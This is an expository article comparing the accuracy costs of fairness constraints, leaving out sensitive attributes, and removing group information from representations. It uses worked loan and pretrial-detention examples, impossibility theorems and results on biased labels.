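# The accuracy cost of fairness constraints, compared with leaving out or removing sensitive information

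## Three ways to handle a sensitive attribute in a predictive model

Lenders, employers, hospitals and public agencies use predictive models to help decide whom to approve, interview, treat or investigate. These models use patterns in past cases with known outcomes to estimate the outcomes of new cases. The estimates often differ between men and women, or between Black and white people, sometimes because the groups' circumstances differ and sometimes because the records reflect earlier discrimination. Algorithmic fairness, a field that combines machine learning with law and political philosophy, studies these differences and what to do about them.

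A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, for which unequal treatment is restricted or contested. A developer who wants to keep a model from disadvantaging a group can leave the attribute out of the model's inputs, train the model under a rule that limits the gap between groups on some measure, or remove group information from the internal representation of each case that the model uses to make its prediction. Any of these can reduce accuracy. Researchers disagree about which reduces it most, and about which still works once the population changes.

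### From an application to a decision

Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants, half in group A and half in group B. It has each applicant's features, such as income, credit history and postcode, and the repayment records of earlier borrowers. A learning algorithm fits a function to those records that turns an applicant's features into a score, the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves everyone whose score is above a chosen threshold. The score and threshold together make a classifier. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness (2023), explains how to choose the threshold. If a wrongful approval and a wrongful refusal cost the same, a threshold of one half makes the fewest mistakes. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan should set a higher threshold.

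To keep the arithmetic short, let the score take only two values, 0.9 and 0.4, and let the lender approve at 0.9.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9 (approved) | 800 applicants, 720 would repay | 400 applicants, 360 would repay |
| Score 0.4 (refused) | 200 applicants, 80 would repay | 600 applicants, 240 would repay |
| Base rate of repayment | 80% | 60% |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the positive outcome, here repayment. The model can produce the scores in the table without group membership as an input, because Group B has fewer applicants with the features that go with a high score. Some of those features may be proxies, meaning that they partly reveal an applicant's group, as postcode does in a segregated city.

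Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. The lender is right about 840 applicants in group A and 720 in group B, which makes 78% overall. By comparison, a lender that approved everybody would be right 70% of the time. AUROC is the chance that a random repayer scores higher than a random defaulter, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 whatever share of applicants repay, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For this pool, AUROC is 0.79.

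### Three metrics that clash

Write $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay, $\hat Y=1$ for an approval, $S$ for the score and $G$ for the group. Demographic parity asks for equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B)$$

The lender fails badly, with 80% against 40%. Whether that is a fault depends on the case. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) objects that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. Demographic parity also allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match.

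They proposed equalized odds instead, which compares like with like:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=B)\quad\text{for } y=0,1$$

For $y=1$ this equalises the true positive rate, the share of repayers who get a loan. For $y=0$ it equalises the false positive rate, the share of defaulters who get one. The lender fails this criterion too, because repayers have a 90% chance of approval in group A and 60% in group B, while defaulters have a 40% chance in group A and 10% in group B. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which equalises only the true positive rate.

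Calibration by group concerns the meaning of the score:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,G=g)=s\quad\text{for every score } s \text{ and each group } g$$

The lender does perfectly on this one. In each group, exactly 90% of applicants with a score of 0.9 repay, and exactly 40% of those with a score of 0.4 do.

So the same decisions are fair on one metric and unfair on two, and a better algorithm would not in general resolve it. A public quarrel over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, had this shape. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, went through the records of 6,150 defendants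 in Broward County and found that both sides had their facts right. The base rates were 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants, and she showed that this difference was enough to force the conflict. For any classifier,

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

where $p$ is the base rate, FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, and PPV is the precision, the share of positive predictions that turn out correct. The loan pool obeys it. Precision is 90% in both groups, and the formula gives $4\times\tfrac19\times0.9=0.4$ for group A and $1.5\times\tfrac19\times0.6=0.1$ for group B. If two groups have the same precision, short of 100%, and the same true positive rate above zero, then unequal base rates leave them with unequal false positive rates.

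Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this result for whole scores. They replaced equal error rates with a weaker condition, that repayers have the same average score in both groups and that defaulters do too. A score can meet this condition and be calibrated by group only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Their proof also covers rules that have no access to group membership, so leaving the attribute out does not remove the conflict. A score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the data come close to one of the two exceptions.

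Demographic parity fits no better with the other two. A group's approval rate is $p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the gap in approval rates is

$$(p_A-p_B)(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

and with unequal base rates this is zero only when repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan, which makes the decision worthless as a prediction. As for calibration, the average of a calibrated score within a group equals that group's base rate, so its distribution cannot be the same in both groups when the base rates are not. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive all these conflicts from one identity and add a broader warning. Whenever the groups' features differ in distribution, a model can pass any finite list of fairness criteria and still fail some further one, even with equal base rates. Anyone who reports the price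 of "fairness" is therefore reporting the price of a particular metric.

### What each approach changes

Leaving the attribute out changes only the model's inputs. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017) defines fairness through unawareness as making no explicit use of protected attributes in prediction. The lender deletes the group column, trains as before, and makes decisions without it. A model that receives the attribute as an input is an aware model.

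Unawareness is the obvious default where the law forbids basing a decision on the attribute, since a model without the column cannot use it directly. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) give the example of US creditors, who they say must treat applicants fairly without collecting or using information on race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Their survey also notes that group metrics need this information. A lender that never records applicants' groups cannot compute the difference in approval rates between them.

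A fairness constraint changes what the training procedure optimises. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction loss. Constrained training looks for the smallest loss among models whose gap on a chosen metric stays within a limit $\varepsilon$, or, in the softer variant, adds the gap to the loss with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_f\ \text{loss}(f)\ \text{ subject to }\ \text{gap}(f)\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_f\ \text{loss}(f)+\lambda\cdot\text{gap}(f)$$

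The lender needs the sensitive attribute during training to measure the gap. When it decides on a new applicant, it needs the attribute only if it uses an aware model.

The idea of minimising loss under a fairness constraint owes much to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011; conference version 2012). Its constraint applies to individuals and relies on an agreed measure of how similar two applicants are for the task at hand. Their approval probabilities may differ by no more than the distance between them, so two people at distance 0.1 may have probabilities at most 0.1 apart. "Awareness" refers to this similarity measure, not to the use of race or sex as an input. Most tasks have no agreed measure of this kind, which *Fairness Through Awareness* acknowledges is its hardest problem, and much of the later work constrains group metrics instead.

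Representation removal works on the internal numerical description of each case, the representation, and tries to alter it until nobody can predict the sensitive attribute from it. It goes back to Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. Their method describes each person by a set of probabilities of belonging to a handful of prototypes, typical cases whose positions the algorithm learns. Training minimises

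$$L=A_z L_z+A_x L_x+A_y L_y$$

Here $L_z$ adds up, over the prototypes, the difference between the two groups' average probabilities of belonging to each, and is zero when the groups are spread over the prototypes in the same way. $L_x$ measures the error in reconstructing the original features from the prototypes, and $L_y$ measures the error in predicting the outcome. The weights $A_z$, $A_x$ and $A_y$ set how much each term counts. Zemel and colleagues envisaged an impartial body building the representation and lenders then building whatever models they liked on top of it. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same scenario with adversarial training, in which one model is trained to predict the group from the representation, and the model that produces the representation is trained to make that prediction fail.

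Removal requires the sensitive attribute during training, because an algorithm cannot learn to hide group membership without data on it. It usually does not need the attribute for new cases, but one version of the 2013 method does, because it weights the features differently for each group.

Much of the later evidence relies on comparisons with post-processing, which leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its outputs, usually by giving each group its own threshold. In the form that Hardt and colleagues introduced, the final decision depends only on the score and the group, with some randomness where exact equality requires it. To reach demographic parity, the lender in the example could keep its decisions for group A and approve another 400 applicants from group B with scores of 0.4. Both approval rates would be 80%, and accuracy would fall from 78% to 74%. To reach equalized odds, the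 lender would approve all of group B's high scorers, along with a random ten in every thirteen of group A's high scorers and three in every thirteen of group B's low scorers. The true positive rate would then be 69% and the false positive rate 31% in both groups. The groups would differ on the other metrics, as the proofs require: approval rates would still be unequal, at 62% for group A and 54% for group B, and 90% of approved applicants from group A would repay, compared with 77% from group B.

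| Approach | What it changes | Attribute in training? | Attribute when deciding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | Inputs | No | No |
| Fairness constraint | Training objective | Yes | Only in an aware model |
| Representation removal | Representation | Yes | Usually not |
| Post-processing | Thresholds applied to the score | Only to set the thresholds | Yes |

Post-processing takes little work because the lender keeps its existing model. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends it for proprietary or older systems already in use. But at the moment of decision, post-processing openly treats two applicants with the same score differently because of their group, which is what a ban on basing decisions on the attribute is meant to prevent.

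### Two confusions in the evidence

Deleting the column for race or sex, which people often call "removing" the attribute, leaves most of the information in the data. Barocas and colleagues point out that a single feature with a tiny correlation to gender, such as having visited a particular website, is nearly useless for guessing gender, but a whole browsing history is not. As an idealised example, suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and the averages of each feature in two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best guess of the group is then right 54% of the time from one feature, 84% from a hundred and 98% from four hundred. With that many features, a model without the group column can infer the group from the rest and make practically the same predictions.

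In the loan pool, someone who knows only an applicant's score, and guesses group A for 0.9 and group B for 0.4, is right 70% of the time. So an experiment that deletes a column and finds accuracy unharmed doesn't show how much accuracy would fall if group information were removed, which may be far more.

It is also a mistake to treat removal and constraints as different in kind. The term $A_z L_z$ in the 2013 objective has the same form as the weighted penalty in constrained training, and Zemel and colleagues call statistical parity (another name for demographic parity) "a regularizer incorporated into the classification objective". Ferrara likewise puts fair representation learning in the same class as constraints and penalty terms. Removal applies the penalty to the representation, while constrained training applies it to the final decision, and this difference can make removal the stricter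 of the two. If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, so does anything computed from it, and every decision that any lender bases on it satisfies demographic parity. By the formula for the approval gap, when base rates differ, no such decision can also satisfy equalized odds unless it is useless as a prediction.

In practice, developers rarely take removal that far. Matsui Smola and Smola trained three kinds of fair representation, each with a weight that trades fairness against accuracy, as $\lambda$ does for a constraint. A low weight leaves much of the group information in place. A finding that removal reduced accuracy less than a constraint did is hard to interpret without knowing how large both weights were and how much of the gap each method closed.

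## Mathematical results on what a fairness constraint costs

Part of the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint follows from the definitions, whatever data and algorithm the developer uses. Another part is lost because training algorithms cannot work directly with most fairness metrics, so developers train on a substitute.

### From a fairness metric to a training objective

Take demographic parity. Write $w$ for the parameters of the lender's model and $d_w(x)$ for an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary, which is positive when the model approves. With $N_A$ and $N_B$ applicants in the two groups, the gap in the training data is

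$$\text{gap}(w)=\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i\in A}\mathbf 1[d_w(x_i)>0]-\frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{i\in B}\mathbf 1[d_w(x_i)>0]$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Constrained training penalises the size of this gap with the weight $\lambda$ or keeps it within the limit $\varepsilon$.

Most training algorithms change the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. The parity gap has no such direction, because a tiny change in $w$ normally flips no decisions and leaves the gap unchanged. When one applicant from group A does cross the boundary, the gap jumps by $1/N_A$. Developers therefore use a smooth substitute for the gap.

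Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, chose the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i}(z_i-\bar z)\,d_w(x_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and $\bar z$ is its average. Training minimises the loss while keeping this quantity between $-c$ and $c$. For logistic regression and similar models the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Because of this, the limit can also be rewritten as a penalty with a suitable weight. Zafar and colleagues also considered the reverse problem, minimising the covariance while keeping the loss within a set percentage of its unconstrained value. They meant this version for employers who can show a business need for accuracy.

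However, the covariance equals $N_AN_B/N^2$ times the difference between the two groups' average distances, and does not depend on approvals. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 applicants in group A sit at distance 1 and 200 at −4, while in group B 200 sit at 4 and 800 at −1. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is too, yet the model approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that many stand-ins share this weakness and that a model can satisfy one while being "surprisingly unfair". *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) plotted two common stand-ins against the true parity gap on a toy data set, found that neither tracked it, and proposed a closer one based on the hyperbolic tangent.

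A poor stand-in can also rule out models that meet the fairness metric exactly. Suppose a model approves half of each group, with group A's applicants at distances 3 and −1 and group B's at 1 and −3. Demographic parity holds exactly, but the covariance is 0.5, so a limit near zero excludes the model, and the lender may lose accuracy without making approval rates any more equal. When a loose stand-in allows a large gap, the developer has to tighten the limit until the real gap is acceptable, which can exclude more good models. Experiments with crude stand-ins may therefore overstate how much the metric itself reduces accuracy.

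Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, used a smoothed step, a curve between 0 and 1 that the developer can make as steep as needed. If the curve gives every approved applicant at least $1-\gamma$ and every refused applicant at most $\gamma$, its estimate of each group's approval rate is off by at most $\gamma$, and its estimate of the gap between groups is off by at most $2\gamma$. The covariance has no such guarantee, because distances have no upper limit.

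Khatti and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks, Adult (32,561 people, with sex as the sensitive attribute) and Law School (20,798 people, with race). The constraint required the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates to be at least a chosen fraction of the higher. A fraction of 0.8 matches the four-fifths rule in US employment law. With an ordinary S-shaped curve, the trained models fell well short of the requested fraction. Once they multiplied the distances by 50, which steepens the curve, the requested and achieved fractions nearly matched. At 0.8, training accuracy was 90% on Law School and 81% on Adult. A second constraint, on a measure they call equal impact, barely changed accuracy on Law School but cut it to 76% on Adult.

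Some of their models were not convex, and for those the penalty and the hard limit were no longer interchangeable. On the Law School dataset, a heavier penalty did not always produce a smaller gap, and penalties reduced accuracy more than limits did. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* describes another way to enforce a hard limit. It converts the constrained problem into a sequence of ordinary classification problems in which mistakes about different people are weighted differently, and produces a classifier that makes some decisions at random.

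### Why the best achievable accuracy cannot rise

Suppose the developer could find the best possible model for a known population. A fairness constraint limits the search to models that satisfy it, and the best of these cannot be better than the best of all models. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, use the term "fairness frontier" for the curve showing the extra loss of the best model at each required level of fairness, compared with the best model under no requirement. This extra loss never falls as the requirement tightens, and it is zero as long as the unconstrained optimum meets the requirement. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) makes the same point about zero loss for demographic parity.

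How far a fairness constraint can be tightened before it reduces accuracy depends on how the outcome and the sensitive attribute are related. Menon and Williamson show that a constraint has little effect on accuracy when group membership is hard to predict from the features, or when the people likely to have the positive outcome are not mostly those likely to belong to one group. They also prove that, for metrics such as the parity gap, the trade-off frontier is convex, so each further reduction of the same size in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. As the constraint tightens, decisions change first for the applicants closest to the threshold. If the threshold is a 50% chance of repaying, approving someone with a 49% chance barely reduces accuracy on average, while approving someone with a 20% chance reduces it considerably more.

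These results apply to the best achievable model on the population it was designed for. A model fitted to a few thousand records falls short of that, and a fairness constraint may happen to keep it from fitting quirks of the sample and so improve its accuracy on new cases.

Some of the approaches can be ranked by accuracy using the same reasoning. Decisions based on a representation with no group information all satisfy demographic parity, so a developer searching under a parity constraint with the same inputs could also choose them. Complete removal therefore cannot be more accurate than the best constrained model. This counts against the hypothesis that constraints reduce accuracy more than removal does, at least when removal is complete and the metric is demographic parity. Leaving out the attribute is also a restriction, but it doesn't reduce accuracy if the other inputs are good enough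 proxies for the attribute. Neither leaving out the attribute nor constraining a model that uses it is always more accurate.

### A different threshold for each group

In the loan pool, with 1,000 applicants in each group, approving only those with a 90% chance of repaying left a gap of 40 points in approval rates. Let $p$ be an applicant's chance of repaying. Approving the applicant instead of refusing changes the expected number of correct decisions by $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. If the applicant belongs to group B, the approval also narrows the parity gap by 1/1,000. Let $\mu$ be the number of correct decisions the lender would give up to close the gap from 100 percentage points to zero. It should approve a member of group B when

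$$2p-1+\frac{\mu}{1000}>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac12-\frac{\mu}{2000}$$

and a member of group A when $p>\tfrac12+\tfrac{\mu}{2000}$. Everyone in group B gets the same bonus and everyone in group A the same handicap, which amounts to one threshold per group. At $\mu=200$ the thresholds are 40% and 60%. The lender still approves group A's high scorers and is indifferent about group B's low scorers, so it can approve as many of them as it needs. Each 10 points off the gap costs one point of accuracy, and parity costs four.

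Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved the general result for pretrial detention decisions in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. To prevent as much violent crime as possible for a given cost of detention, the best unconstrained rule applies one risk threshold to all defendants. Under demographic parity, the best rule detains the same share of each group, taking the riskiest defendants in each, so each group has its own threshold.

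The best rule under equal false positive rates also sets a risk threshold for each group, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose a rule detains some low-risk members of a group while releasing some riskier ones. The court can release those low-risk defendants and instead detain enough of the riskier ones to keep the number of people wrongly detained unchanged. Because a riskier defendant is less likely to be wrongly detained, this swap increases the total number detained, and the increase consists entirely of people who would have committed a violent crime. The court can make such a swap unless the rule already uses a threshold for each group.

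Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues also obtained group thresholds for equal opportunity. In *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, Alabdulmohsin (2020) extended the result to a broader class of metrics, with random decisions at the threshold where necessary. These proofs are a strong argument for post-processing, because a developer with accurate risk estimates and permission to use the sensitive attribute at decision time can reach the optimum without retraining.

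Without that permission, the optimum takes a more awkward form. For demographic parity, Menon and Williamson derive the threshold

$$c+\lambda\left(\Pr(A\mid x)-\bar c\right)$$

where $c$ is the ordinary threshold, $\Pr(A\mid x)$ is the chance that someone with features $x$ belongs to group A, and $\bar c$ is one half when the groups are equally large. With $c=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.2$, an aware model has the thresholds of 60% and 40% from the loan pool. An unaware one gives an applicant whose features suggest an 80% chance of belonging to group A a threshold of 56%, even if that applicant belongs to group B. The best constrained model without the attribute thus works partly by guessing it. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) finds that individual threshold corrections remain optimal with several sensitive attributes at once.

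Corbett-Davies and colleagues also quantified the loss from fairness constraints, using data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They trained a risk model on every feature except race; adding race did not improve its AUROC. They then chose thresholds that detained 30% of defendants under each constraint and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

| Constraint | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom a safety-only rule would release |
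|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Parity among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The safety-only rule detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% and 14%, respectively. Leaving race out did not measurably reduce performance in this data set. Constraining the outcome did, but only the constraints closed a gap between the groups.

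### A floor on error under demographic parity

For demographic parity there is a lower limit on error that no algorithm can beat. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the base rates and let $q$ be the share of each group that the model selects. If 60% of a group would repay and the model selects 45%, then at least 15% of the group would repay but get refused. If the model selects more people than would repay, the surplus consists of mistaken approvals. Either way, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and $q$, and so

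$$\text{Err}_A+\text{Err}_B\;\ge\;|p_A-q|+|q-p_B|\;\ge\;|p_A-p_B|$$

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a predictor satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of at least half that difference. This holds for every predictor that satisfies demographic parity, whatever representation it uses.

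Suppose two equally large groups of loan applicants have repayment rates of 60% and 30%, and a model predicts every outcome correctly. If the model must approve 45% of each group, it rejects 15% of the first group although they would repay and approves 15% of the second although they would not. Its decisions are wrong for 15% of all applicants, and better data would not reduce that error.

The sum of the two groups' error rates is the same for any selection rate between 30% and 60%, but the selection rate determines which group the errors fall on. At 60%, they all fall on the second group, and 30% of its members get the wrong decision. At 30%, they all fall on the first group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, also point out that one group may bear the whole loss of accuracy. Group size matters because the floor applies to the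 sum of the two error rates, not to the average over people. If the second group makes up only a tenth of the population, a developer who wants the highest overall accuracy selects 60% of everyone. The overall error rate is then 3%, but the second group's is 30%.

A looser constraint reduces the minimum error but doesn't eliminate it. If the selection rates may differ by 10 points, the two groups' error rates must still add up to at least 20%. Under the four-fifths rule, the perfect predictor makes the fewest errors by selecting 60% of the first group and 48% of the second. If the groups are the same size, it misclassifies 9% of people.

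Equalized odds does not reduce the accuracy of a perfect predictor. Such a predictor selects everyone who would repay and nobody else, so both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, suggest that this is why some researchers report negligible accuracy losses, since their studies often use equalized odds on problems where prediction is already good.

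With a weak model, the order can reverse. In the loan pool, demographic parity leaves accuracy at 74%. Under exact equalized odds, the lender's most accurate option with its scores is to approve everybody, which satisfies the metric trivially and is right 70% of the time. Constraints can also reduce an imperfect model's accuracy when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk but a different spread, and a single threshold still produced unequal detention and false positive rates. The floor therefore measures only the accuracy that parity would lose even with perfect prediction, and the actual loss is often higher.

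### Overcompensation

Whether that cost is worth paying depends on where the gap comes from. Write the observed gap between groups as

$$D=D_{\text{real}}+D_{\text{bias}}$$

where $D_{\text{bias}}$ is the part that comes from discrimination in the records, or from influences that the decision-maker has no justification for using, and $D_{\text{real}}$ is the rest. Suppose both are positive and a correction shrinks the gap by $C$. It overcompensates if $C>D_{\text{bias}}$, and the amount of overcompensation is $C-D_{\text{bias}}$. Forcing the gap to zero means $C=D$, which corrects both parts and overcompensates by exactly $D_{\text{real}}$.

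In the earlier example, the base rates were 60% and 30%. Suppose the second figure is too low because the records wrongly list some people in that group as defaulters. If 40% really repaid, 10 points of the 30-point gap are bias and 20 are real. A model that reproduces the records perfectly is then wrong about 10% of the second group, or 5% of people overall. Demographic parity removes the real 20 points as well as the bias, so it is wrong about at least 10% of people. If 55% really repaid, reproducing the records gives an error rate of 12.5%, while a parity rule could get as low as 2.5%. When the groups are the same size and prediction is perfect, demographic parity can be more accurate than reproducing the records only if more than half of the recorded gap is bias.

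Equalized odds has the opposite weakness. It is measured against the recorded outcomes, so predictions that exactly reproduce the biased records satisfy it and leave the 10 points of bias in place. Zafar and colleagues consider proportional outcomes a suitable goal when the training data consist of biased past decisions, but a rather misleading one when unbiased outcomes are available and can explain the difference.

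### Correcting only part of the gap

Removing only the biased part requires a way to distinguish it from the other part. Plecko and Bareinboim use a causal diagram. Group membership may affect the outcome directly or through intermediate variables such as education. The two may also be associated because of background variables, such as age, that membership does not cause. A developer decides which of these paths count as unfair and looks for the best predictor with no effect along them. Along the remaining paths, the predictor must keep the effects found in the recorded outcome.

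The path-specific excess loss is the rise in prediction loss when one more path is closed:

$$\text{PSEL}(S\to S')=\text{loss of the best predictor fair along } S'-\text{loss of the best predictor fair along } S$$

where $S$ is the set of paths already closed and $S'$ adds another. A simplified version of their linear example shows how it works. Let $X$ be 1 for group A and 0 for group B, in equal numbers, let $W$ be income, and let $Y$ be the recorded amount that a borrower repays:

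$$W=X+\text{noise},\qquad Y=2X+W+\text{noise}$$

The noise in income has a variance of 1. Group A's average recorded repayment is 3 units higher than group B's: 2 units come from the direct path and 1 comes through income.

| Predictor | Gap in average prediction | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained: $2X+W$ | 3 | 0 |
| Direct path closed: $1+W$ | 1 | 1 |
| Both paths closed: 1.5 for everyone | 0 | 3.25 |
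| Parity only: $1.5+W-X$ | 0 | 2.25 |

If the direct path is bias and the income path is not, the second predictor corrects exactly the biased part. Also closing the income path overcompensates by 1 unit and adds 2.25 to the squared error. The last predictor closes the gap with less added error than the third because it still uses income, measured against the group average. It subtracts 1 unit from the prediction for every member of group A, which cancels the effect of income on the average gap.

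The loss from closing a path depends on the order in which the developer closes the paths. Closing the income path first gives losses of 1.25 for income and 2 for the direct path, whereas closing the direct path first gives 2.25 and 1. To compare paths, Plecko and Bareinboim average over all possible orders, which here gives losses of 1.75 and 1.5, and divide the average reduction in the gap by the average loss. Closing the direct path removes 1.33 units of the gap per unit of loss, compared with 0.57 for the income path. They conclude from real data sets that causal fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension.

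The split requires the developer to know which variables lie between group membership and the outcome and which are background. It also assumes that no unmeasured factor distorts the effects, though statistical bounds can relax this assumption somewhat. Someone must also decide which paths are unjustified, and the data cannot settle that. For example, US employment law may let an employer use a variable correlated with race if the job requires it. A direct path isn't necessarily biased, since sex can directly affect the risk of a disease, and an indirect path through income can carry the effects of earlier discrimination. If bias has entered the outcome along a path that the developer keeps open, the method preserves it.

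### Loss measured against the records

These results all measure loss against the recorded outcome. In the linear example, closing the direct path raises squared error by 1 unit when measured against recorded repayments. But suppose the direct path exists only because staff recorded group B's repayments 2 units too low. Measured against what borrowers really paid, the unconstrained predictor has an excess error of 2 and the constrained one has an excess error of 1, so the constraint improves accuracy.

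The Broward estimates have the same problem because they count arrests, not crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could lead to more arrests of Black defendants for the same conduct, making white defendants look safer than they are. They think the problem is smaller for violent crime, where the racial make-up of those arrested matches victims' reports. Their measure of benefit also omits long-term effects. For example, they note that offering more loans to minorities might bring later benefits by making up for past under-investment.

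If group B really did repay 2 units less, the constraint would make predictions less accurate. Both histories would leave the same records, so nobody can tell from the records alone which one happened.

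## Simulations and data sets in which the true outcome is known

Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating the data. They assign each person a true outcome, distort some of the records, train models on the distorted records as a real developer would, and then score the models against the true outcomes. A few real data sets allow a similar test because they contain two sets of labels (the outcomes that an algorithm learns to predict), one less biased than the other.

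A change to the 60/30 loan example shows how far the two scores can diverge. Groups A and B are equal in size, and the features still reveal perfectly who would repay. In both groups 60% would repay, but the records list half of B's repayers, chosen at random, as defaulters. The features cannot separate mislabelled repayers from correctly labelled ones, so every repayer in group B appears to have a 50% chance of repaying. Judged against the records, approving all of these repayers produces as many mistakes as refusing them all, but a lender that refuses them is actually wrong about 30% of all applicants.

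Demographic parity breaks the tie. Group A's records favour approving 60%, so the lender also approves 60% of group B, starting with those who look most likely to repay. These are exactly the true repayers, and every decision is correct. If the records mislabel six in ten of B's repayers instead of half, ordinary training prefers to refuse them all, and accuracy on the records moves in the wrong direction:

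| B's repayers mislabelled | Rule | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Unconstrained, refusing all of B | 85% | 70% |
| 50% | Demographic parity | 85% | 100% |
| 60% | Unconstrained, refusing all of B | 88% | 70% |
| 60% | Demographic parity | 82% | 100% |

With 60% mislabelled, the constraint appears to reduce accuracy by 6 points and really raises it by 30.

This works only if group A's correct records outweigh group B's false ones. Let $r$ be group B's share of the population and $\nu$ the share of its repayers whom the records mislabel. As the common approval rate rises towards 60%, recorded mistakes fall in proportion to

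$$(1-r)+r(1-2\nu)=1-2r\nu$$

With groups of equal size, this is positive unless every repayer is mislabelled. If group B makes up 70% of applicants and the records mislabel 80% of its repayers, it is negative, and the lender does best on the records by refusing everybody. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) derive a general condition for parity that reduces to this one when mislabelling is the only problem.

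### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

The idea that a fairness constraint can repair biased data goes back to *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019). In the paper's model, the best classifier selects the same share of both groups and is wrong about each person with the same probability $\eta$, so the true base rates are equal. The data for group A are unbiased. In group B, each true positive stays in the data with probability $\beta_+$ and each true negative with probability $\beta_-$. Each remaining positive is then mislabeled as negative with probability $\nu$. The developer sees only the biased data and checks the fairness constraint on them.

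They proved that training under equal opportunity, which equalises only the true positive rates, recovers the best classifier if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu)-\eta\beta_-\big]>0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_--\eta\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big]>0$$

The proof first shows that equal opportunity doesn't exclude the best classifier. Because the bias removes or mislabels positives at random, the remaining positives are still a fair sample, so the best classifier has the same true positive rate in both groups even on the biased data. The constraint also means that any classifier that rejects too many qualified people in group B must reject qualified people in group A at the same rate, and group A's records are sound, so those rejections count as errors. Blum and Stangl show that the only alternatives that need checking are rejecting everyone and approving everyone. Under the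 two inequalities, each of these makes more mistakes on the biased data than the best classifier does.

If group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time, both conditions hold unless the bias erases or mislabels all of B's positives. They can fail when group B is large and even the best classifier is often wrong. For example, if the groups are the same size, the best classifier is wrong 40% of the time, and nine in ten of B's positives are missing, the constrained algorithm rejects everyone in both groups.

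Other corrections are more fragile:

| Correction | B's positives missing | B's positives mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers, under the conditions above | Recovers, under the conditions above | Recovers, under the conditions above |
| Equalized odds | Recovers, under the same conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting B's positives | Recovers | Recovers | Can fail |
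| Demographic parity | Fails | Can recover | Fails |

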